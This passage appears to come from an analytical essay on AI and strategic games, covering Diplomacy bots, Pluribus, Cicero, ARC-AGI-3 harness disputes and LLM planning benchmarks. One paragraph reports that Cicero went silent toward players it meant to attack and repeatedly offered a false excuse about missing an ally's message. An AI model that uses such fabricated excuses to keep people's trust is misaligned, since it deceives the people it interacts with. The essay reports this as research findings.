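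Cooperation can be harder still. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents who share a goal but observe different things is *NEXP-complete*. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for problems this hard, but they only suspect it for PPAD. Planning for a team is hard because a plan has to specify what each agent does after every possible series of observations. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each step, a ten-step plan for one agent covers 1,023 situations, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ such plans. An agent working alone can summarize its observations as a single belief about the world and act on that, but a team member's best action also depends on what its teammates have seen, which it doesn't know.

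The number of joint moves grows quickly with the number of players. At the start of Diplomacy, most players have three units with about ten possible orders each, so one player has about 1,000 (10³) combinations. Two players have about 10⁶ between them, and seven have about 10²¹. Russia starts with a fourth unit, and Anthony and colleagues put the total for the first turn at 10²²·³. In a set of 21,831 human games, they found a median of 10⁴⁵·⁸ combinations per movement turn. The median is higher than the first-turn figure because players gain units and the units have more options once they meet.

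These numbers grow further when players anticipate one another. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider n players with b₁, b₂, …, bₙ options who reason d levels deep about what the others expect. The tree has (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)ᵈ branches. For the opening of Diplomacy, two levels of reasoning give about 10⁴⁵ branches.

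### The same map with two players and with seven

From these numbers, Diplomacy's difficulty seems to come from its size. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether size or the number of players matters more. Their program, DORA, learned a version of the game without negotiation ("no-press") entirely through self-play.

DORA was first trained on a popular two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which uses the full map. A single player in Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible moves in a turn, so DORA considers a short list that its network proposes, then looks for improvements by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. Top players of the variant could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted, but DORA still took 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

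The same approach gave a very different result with seven players. If all seven are equally good, each averages a seventh of the points, or 14.3%. One DORA against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, averaged 11.0%. One SearchBot against six DORAs averaged 1.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy of the original scored 7.5% against six copies of the new version, and one copy of the new version scored 3.2% against six copies of the original.

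Since the two versions came from the same training method, the likely explanation is that they had learned incompatible habits. This is the Lemonade Stand problem on a larger scale. In Diplomacy, a unit can support another unit's move, but the support only counts if it matches that move exactly, so two players who want to help each other can fail even when each chooses a sensible way to do it.

A version that started from networks trained on human games scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The human data therefore seems to have helped mainly by giving the program the same habits as the players it met. SearchBot learned from people but is only a stand-in for them in these tests.

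### Pluribus and six-player poker

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, where none of the two-player guarantees apply. Brown and Sandholm saw no convincing theory of what a program should aim for in such a game, so they set a practical goal of consistently beating the best humans.

Pluribus works in two stages. Before any match, it learned a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against itself, using an algorithm derived from regret matching. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. To make the game manageable, Pluribus treats similar hands, such as a nine-high and a ten-high straight, as the same and considers at most 14 bet sizes at any decision.

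During a match, Pluribus mostly follows the rough strategy in the first betting round and searches for a better one in later rounds. Searching to the end of a hand would take too long with six players, so it stops partway and assumes that each player will then choose one of four ways to continue: the rough strategy or a variant that leans towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one style of play does badly in this search. Before acting, Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give its cards away.

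Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, 13 professionals, each with over $1 million in career winnings, took turns filling five seats against one copy of the program. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With a big blind (the forced bet that sets the stakes) of $100, that is $4.80 a hand, a very high rate against professionals. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the true margin could be much smaller or larger, but a player with no edge would do this well less than 3% of the time. In the other format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

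The format with five humans is more informative because Pluribus was alone among unfamiliar players, as DORA was among the SearchBots. Pluribus still won, probably because poker gives players little to coordinate on. Anthony and colleagues observe that players often fold until only two are left, and that the rules forbid collusion. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that self-play was enough in poker because players have few chances to cooperate. Pluribus is good evidence that a program can handle five opponents at once, but it never had to choose an ally.

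### Cicero and negotiation

Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. They argue that a program trained by self-play without human data might fail at such a game even with unlimited computing power, because the copies of the program may settle on habits that people don't share. Language is an obvious example. In earlier experiments, programs that learned to negotiate with each other did well at their task but used a language that people could not interpret.

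Cicero therefore keeps its search close to human play. It starts with a network that has learned to predict human moves from the board and the conversation. It then assumes that each player wants a good result but won't stray too far from what people usually do. If people choose an action a with probability τ(a), and its value is Q(a), Cicero's planner gives the action a weight of

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

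and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant λ sets how strongly the prediction sticks to human habits.

Suppose that in some position people defend 80% of the time and attack 20%, but attacking is worth 0.1 more. The probability of an attack rises to only 22% with λ = 1, but to 40% with λ = 0.1 and 97% with λ = 0.02. Cicero uses a smaller λ to choose its own moves than to predict other players' moves, so its predictions stay close to human play while its own moves can be stronger. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which describes Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without negotiation, notes that this kind of planning can predict human moves as well as pure imitation does while playing much better.

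The planner's output also controls what Cicero writes. For each message, the planner selects Cicero's planned moves and the moves that the message should encourage the recipient to make. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then writes a message that fits those moves, such as a request for support into Bulgaria. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan, or would hurt Cicero's prospects, for example by revealing an attack. Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message.

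Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that an AI was in their game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second.

Cicero played well, but the league did not test it against the world's best players, and the format may have suited it. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. Cicero also chose its messages based only on the current turn, without accounting for how they might affect its relationships with other players later.

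Cicero's habits also limited how far other players trusted it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes these habits in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack someone, it often stopped writing to them, because the filters rejected every honest message it could send. After a move that annoyed an ally, it would often apologise for not having seen the ally's message in time. People usually accepted this excuse, but not when Cicero used it on them repeatedly.

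### Replies

The complexity results describe the worst case. Chess generalized to boards of any size is also provably intractable, since the time needed to play it perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board, but programs beat every human player on the standard board. The games in which equilibria are hard to find may be just as unlike the ones people play, and a program can beat people without finding an exact equilibrium. This reply largely answers the computational argument, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty of the Lemonade Stand Game, where anyone can find an equilibrium in seconds.

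Another reply is that Nash equilibrium is the wrong target. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players receive advice from a shared signal, and none of them gains by ignoring it if the others follow it. A traffic light works this way. A standard method finds a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the table of everyone's payoffs, but for one turn of Diplomacy that table would need at least 10²¹ entries.

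Self-play can also reach a looser version, in which each player decides whether to follow the advice before hearing it. Anthony and colleagues proved this, for any number of players, for an idealised form of *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the average of what the others have done so far. Self-play among many players can therefore have a well-defined end point. But copies that train together have a shared history that can act as their signal, while strangers have no such history. The three lemonade sellers have a problem because nobody announces where each should stand.

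The lack of a guarantee may also matter less than it seems. Pluribus won without one, and programs for two-player games often fail to achieve the guarantee that is possible there. KataGo loses to attackers that train against it. In two-player Diplomacy, a program trained to exploit DORA beat it in 90.5% of games.

These replies don't rebut the narrower claim that programs struggle when they have to choose allies and rely on conventions they can't work out alone. Having more than two players doesn't cause this difficulty by itself. Dota 2 has ten players, but Brown and Sandholm treat it as a two-player game because teammates want the same thing and can communicate freely. *Dou dizhu* has three players, but the rules fix the sides once play begins, and the methods behind Ataraxos beat earlier programs at it.

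### Diplomacy and bridge since 2022

Machines do not yet seem to have mastered full Diplomacy or bridge with bidding. In October 2026, Clubic still listed both among the games that machines had not clearly won.

Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus and Cicero as playing variants of Diplomacy at superhuman levels, but Cicero's builders claimed only human-level play. The claim is better supported for Diplodocus, because Zijlstra says that it raised the standard of play in games without negotiation and that he has copied some of its ideas. It could make and break alliances through moves alone. In one game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, invaded Zijlstra's Austria, then made a series of pointless supporting moves that he read as an offer of friendship, and attacked again after he had left himself open.

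In bridge, two pairs compete. Partners can't see each other's cards, and they describe their hands through bids that their opponents also hear. In 2022, a program called NooK outscored world champions in a tournament that left out the bidding, as Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* confirms. Noam Brown, who worked on Pluribus and Cicero, objected that bidding is the hardest part and that the program had not played with humans. According to Fortune (2022), he called bridge "an unsolved challenge for A.I."

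Bridge is probably easier for self-play than Diplomacy, because a bridge program can partner with a copy of itself and so use its own bidding conventions. A program playing Diplomacy against six people has to find its allies among them.

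## The case that general-purpose models are becoming general strategists

For every specialist described so far, engineers had to build a simulator or gather human games before it could learn, and they had to repeat much of that work for the next game. People who hold the third view expect this work to become unnecessary. They think a single general-purpose model will learn whatever game or problem it faces and reason its way to good decisions, as a clever person does with an unfamiliar board game.

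### Knowledge, reasoning and time to think

In this account, a model gets its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. A model trained on text about sieges, auctions and chess endgames starts a new game with ideas that AlphaZero's network lacked. *Reinforcement learning* then rewards the model for reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so it gets better at breaking a problem into steps and detecting its own mistakes. When it meets a new problem, it can reason at length instead of playing millions of practice games.

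*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's post announcing the model it released in September 2026, similarly attributes the company's progress to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (here, getting a model to do what its users intend). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the launch the start of an "AGI era", according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

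Some supporters of this view come from game AI. Noam Brown joined OpenAI in 2023 to look for general versions of the methods he had used in Pluribus and Cicero. In a 2024 talk, he said letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. That program used a search method written for poker, but a reasoning model thinks in words, so it can apply the same process to any problem someone can describe.

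The first striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of the results. Four years of larger models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, raised the score only from 0% to 5%. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Longer reasoning improved the score, but it can take far more computation to make a fairly small gain, since the 172-fold increase only halved the failures. Chollet also noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples.

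### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are static, while their successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

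The games rely only on ideas people pick up without schooling, such as objects that persist, symmetry, gravity, and things that act with a purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. An easy first level teaches the basic mechanics, and later levels combine them with new ones. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition. It made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

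Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. The foundation therefore says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person finishes them all.

The score depends on how many moves the player uses. The human baseline for a level, h, is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model that needs a moves gets a score of

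(h/a)²

for that level, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% for the game, or 10% if it used twice as many moves. A model can earn a little extra on levels where it beats the baseline, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

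### How a model learns a game while playing it

A language model works through one of these games in a loop:

1. The harness sends the current screen as text, with a number for the colour of each cell.
2. The model reasons about what its last move changed and what that suggests about the rules.
3. It writes notes, such as a rule it suspects or a plan it has half completed, and chooses an action.
4. The harness carries out the action and sends the new screen.
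5. The model compares the result with what it expected and revises its notes if they were wrong.

AlphaZero's knowledge of chess is in its weights, but a language model's weights stay the same while it learns a new game. Everything it learns about the game is in the conversation, and it loses whatever drops out.

Space runs out quickly. A screen has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its models use roughly one token, the unit of text a model processes, for each cell. A limit of 175,000 tokens leaves room for about 42 screens, but a single late level can take 50 moves. One solution is to delete the oldest messages. Another is *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the conversation so far and continues from the summary. If the model saw a grey block slide until it hit a wall early in a game, deletion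 would eventually remove those screens and the model may have to rediscover the rule, whereas compaction can replace them with one sentence stating it.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later examined 160 attempts by two newer models to see why they failed. The models noticed what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into an understanding of how the game worked, and they mistook the games for ones they already knew, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

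The table shows what happened next. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The provider adapter also uses the company's own features for compaction and for carrying over the model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Score reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
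| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

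In December the foundation also announced the results of its competition, which used the other private set and required systems to run without internet access. Tufa Labs, a research company, won with 72.56%. The runner-up, Fields Model, finished 1.4 points behind among 4,923 teams, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Competitors built these systems for the contest, so their scores are weaker evidence of generality than the commercial models' scores.

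Tufa Labs' own history is more telling, and it matches what the third view predicts. In the summer of 2025 it won a preview contest with 12.58%, using a small network that learned during play which actions changed the screen and then tried many of them. ARC Prize reports that when Tufa Labs took a mid-competition prize a year later, it had kept its harness generic and gained most from better base models, while tools its engineers built by hand made results worse.

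Commercial games also provide some evidence. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended. But this is one success at a sequel to a well-known game, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would win or how well it would do at something less familiar.

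### The world models that Astra wrote for itself

The earlier models failed because they didn't form a working picture of the game. Astra forms one and writes it down, and ARC Prize found that it invents a compact shorthand for each game. In one game with parts that lengthen and shorten, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. In another it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other notes list which cell to click for each operation.

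Together, these notes are a world model in the sense used earlier, because they let Astra predict the result of a move before making it. MuZero also learned world models, but only through long practice at each game, while Astra writes its models during its first attempt. The comparison favors Astra because it began with knowledge from its pretraining, but the view's supporters would say that this advantage supports their case.

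With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and, on average, 51.7% fewer moves per level. Once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves even when it succeeded. Astra's best run, however, cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus if they finished it.

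Astra goes further when it can run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these runs separately because its human testers had no such tools. The runs also bring Astra closer to the specialists, since it was searching in a small simulator, though it built that simulator itself.

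### Which harness score counts

Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games, depending on the harness. The argument over which score to believe began before Astra's release. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, OpenAI examined its attempts and blamed the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

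OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the argument is reasonable, since a person who forgot their thoughts after every move would also do badly.

The foundation kept the interface bare because, as *ARC-AGI-3* argues, a general intelligence should not need outside help designed for the task. The paper reports that with a harness researchers had developed on a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had built their own understanding into the harness, and that understanding did not carry over to the second game.

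The Decoder reports that Chollet, replying to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses that people had made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia, so such scores partly reflect the software around the model.

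The full results for Astra show how much the harness matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning generally helps a lot with the standard harness but hardly matters with the adapter, where Astra scores 96.7% even at the setting called "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to carry over, so compaction may explain more of the improvement than retained reasoning does. The table also complicates the claim that computation at the time of use makes these models general, because much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness may go into rederiving things the model had already worked out and lost.

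The adapter score seems the better guide to whether one trained system can handle a game that is new to it, because the adapter contains nothing about the games. The standard harness is better for comparing companies and tracking progress over time. Even on that harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months, so the dispute is only about how large the advance was.

### Other explanations for the rise

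Developers may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could do this for the earlier puzzles by having a model generate new ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC-AGI.

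The same may have happened with ARC-AGI-3, because developers have had 25 public games to imitate since March 2026. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but it can still practise on similar games. Such practice would make Astra's score less impressive but would not fully explain it, because the private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones and Astra completed nearly all of them.

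Alternatively, the models may have become better at seeing the grid rather than at planning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had argued the opposite because Opus 4.6 reached 97.1% on one game with screens in the same format. But the test harness let the model run code on past screens, which could have helped it see as well as plan. If perception was the main obstacle, the rise in scores is weaker evidence of better strategic reasoning.

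Astra's improvement was also uneven. TNW reports that it scored 61 on a broad index of other tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. A large jump on one test of generality, with no change on an average of many others, suggests that part of the gain was specific to this kind of task. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

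### One player and fixed rules

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for degree 3 of generality in single-player puzzles. Strategy, as defined at the start, depends on what others choose, and no one else makes choices in these games. ARC Prize describes them as deterministic, closed-ended and tightly bounded in format. Some contain guards and patrols, but a player can work out a patrol's rule and then rely on it. Nothing changes on the screen while the player thinks, and most people who finish a game do so in a few minutes.

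Relying on a rule is risky against an opponent. A Stratego player who notices that you only advance a piece confidently when it is strong will start avoiding those pieces, and your best reply is to advance some weak ones the same way. Experiments are also riskier. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can press a key to see what happens, and many mistakes waste only a few moves. But testing a theory about a rival, by bluffing or breaking a small promise, gives the rival information too, and the test can't be undone.

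The training methods behind the rise may also have trouble with such problems. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. A puzzle level can be checked this way because the player either completes it or doesn't. The outcome of a negotiation is rarely so clear, since an agreement may look good for years before it fails, and nobody can replay the negotiation to see whether a tougher offer would have worked.

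Games with opponents at least have a winner and a loser, and companies can train language models on them. The results so far are much weaker than on ARC-AGI-3. StarCraft play in Swerdlow's tests, for example, was at a beginner's level.

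## The case that language models need an outside planner or simulator

When GPT-6 Astra could run code in one of the ARC-AGI-3 mazes, it wrote programs to find routes and predict what the guards would do. People who hold the fourth view think this is the right division of labour. They argue that a language model is good at suggesting actions and describing rules, but that an exact planner or simulator has to work out where the actions lead. The view comes mainly from researchers in automated planning, who have spent over fifty years writing programs that find sequences of actions.

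### Checking a plan step by step

A standard toy problem in planning is stacking blocks with a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models, includes a problem that starts with a red block on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to get the orange block on the red one.

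The state is a list of facts about where each block is, whether the hand is empty, and which blocks are *clear*, meaning nothing is on top of them. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. For example, before the hand can pick up a block from the table, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear. Afterwards, the hand is holding the block. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

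Suppose a language model proposes to take yellow off orange, pick up orange, and stack orange on red. A checker goes through the plan in order and updates the list of facts:

1. Take yellow off orange. Yellow is clear and the hand is empty, so the action is legal. The hand now holds yellow, and orange is clear.
2. Pick up orange. Orange is on the table and clear, but the hand is holding yellow. The checker stops and reports that step 2 needs an empty hand.

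The model can fix this by putting yellow on the table after step 1. The new four-step plan passes because every precondition holds and the last step achieves the goal. The checker doesn't need to be able to find a plan. It makes one pass through the steps, while finding a plan may require considering a number of sequences that grows exponentially with their length.

Researchers write these facts and actions in PDDL, a standard language. A *planner* is a program that reads a problem in PDDL and searches for a plan. The same planner can plan how to stack blocks, route trucks or run lifts without retraining, so it isn't narrow in the way a chess engine is. But someone has to write the rules in PDDL first, and classical planning assumes that nobody else acts and that every action has its expected effect.

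### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is the best-known advocate of pairing language models with exact checkers. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) distinguish knowing about a task from assembling a plan that works. A model that has read thousands of wedding plans can list everything a wedding needs, but following the list may not get the venue unlocked before the caterers arrive. Planning is hard because one step can undo what another needs, as when the yellow block fills the hand needed to pick up a different block.

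They doubted that language models could handle these interactions alone, partly because a model takes about the same time to produce each word however hard the question is. They also found that models could not reliably check their own work. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. It did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected correct ones.

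Their alternative, which they call LLM-Modulo, works in a loop:

1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Exact checkers test the plan. One might check preconditions and another the budget.
3. If they all accept the plan, the system returns it.
4. If not, the system puts the errors into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

Any plan the loop produces is correct if the checkers have the right rules. But the loop may produce nothing, because the model may never propose a correct plan. In early tests, the loop raised success at block-stacking to 82% within 15 rounds. Success reached only about 10% on a version with disguised words, where the model's proposals were too poor for the checkers' error reports to help much.

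The loop has a more basic limitation in strategy. A checker can confirm that a chess move is legal, but whether the move is good depends on how the opponent replies. Finding good moves therefore also requires a simulator and a search through the replies.

### LeCun's argument for learned world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks language models lack a way to predict the consequences of actions, but he wants the system to learn to do this. In "Why LLMs Will Never Get Us to AGI", a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, he dismissed the idea that more synthetic data, more human trainers and more reinforcement learning would turn language models into superintelligence.

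LeCun considers text a poor source of knowledge about how the world behaves. In the design he proposed in 2022, a system learns largely from video and other sensory data. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel. It then searches for actions that it predicts will turn out well. MuZero plans in a similar way, though only within one game at a time.

Kambhampati disagrees with part of this. In a 2026 interview on the same podcast, *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he called a focus on video alone the wrong bet. His objection seems right for strategy among several players. A video of a negotiation shows people talking, but their words contain the promises they make and the reasons they might break them.

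Language models may also contain more of a world model than LeCun's argument suggests. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on valid plans. Their internal activity could distinguish legal actions from illegal ones, sometimes even when their answers did not. It also encoded some, but not all, facts about the current state. Training on random sequences of legal actions, which cover more situations than good plans do, improved the result.

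### Disguised blocks and the Tower of Hanoi

Mystery Blocksworld is the disguised version of PlanBench's block problems. It keeps the rules but replaces the words, so taking one block off another becomes "feast", putting a block down becomes "succumb", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The change doesn't affect a planner, because a planner never uses the meanings of the words.

Language models did much worse when the problems were disguised. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the standard problems, which involve only three to five blocks, but none solved even 5% of the disguised ones. This is strong evidence that the models of the time relied more on familiar words than on the rules.

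OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems impossible, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a free planner, solved every problem in the standard and disguised sets in about an eighth of a second each.

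Adding an exact checker helped o1-preview more than it had helped earlier models. Within seven rounds, the model's success rate on the longer block problems rose from 24% to 98%. In Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo, its success rate rose from 13% to 44%.

The argument became more public in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*. One of their tests was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Leading reasoning models solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as discs were added, even when the prompt gave the method.

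Critics replied within days, noting that a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves, more than the models could write out within their output limits. When the critics asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. Some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles that the models failed were also impossible to solve. Defenders of the paper pointed out that the models began to fail at around eight discs, where the solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the output limits.

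Both sides were partly right, because the output limit explains the failures at 15 discs but not those at eight. However, the Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure hundreds of times without error, not whether it can find a plan.

One test in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) avoids the problem of long answers by asking a model only to choose which of two options is the right next step of a proof. Accuracy still fell sharply as the proofs required more lookahead. Guessing would be right half the time, so the accuracy that remained on the hardest problems was not a sign of reasoning.

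### How newer models plan

These results come from models now well behind the frontier. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including block problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and an exact checker tested their plans. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

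| System | Solved, standard words | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems could be luck, and choosing for each domain the best of the three planners tested would have solved 253. But the claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems of this kind. The models can also produce very long plans. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a problem about lifts, longer than the solution to a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi.

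Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the words were replaced with random strings. It recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it might have been recalling similar problems from its training. But across the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer.

The improvement is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. In one about making sandwiches, it solved 44 of 45 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But it solved fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu in Sokoban (15 to 22) and in planning for planetary rovers (16 to 31). It also used far more computing power than the planners, which remain much better at finding the shortest plan.

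The benefit of adding a planner now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system that turns a problem into PDDL. On four sets of PlanBench problems, the system raised GPT-5 mini's average from 77% to 92%, and GPT-5.4 also did much better with it. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

Acting on a plan may be harder for models than writing one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older models on 50 tasks. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan, but at most 40% when it acted one step at a time and an illegal action ended the attempt. Acting should have been no harder, because an agent could have read the task, written a full plan and then carried it out, but the agents often acted without checking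 the current state. They also recognised impossible tasks less than 10% of the time.

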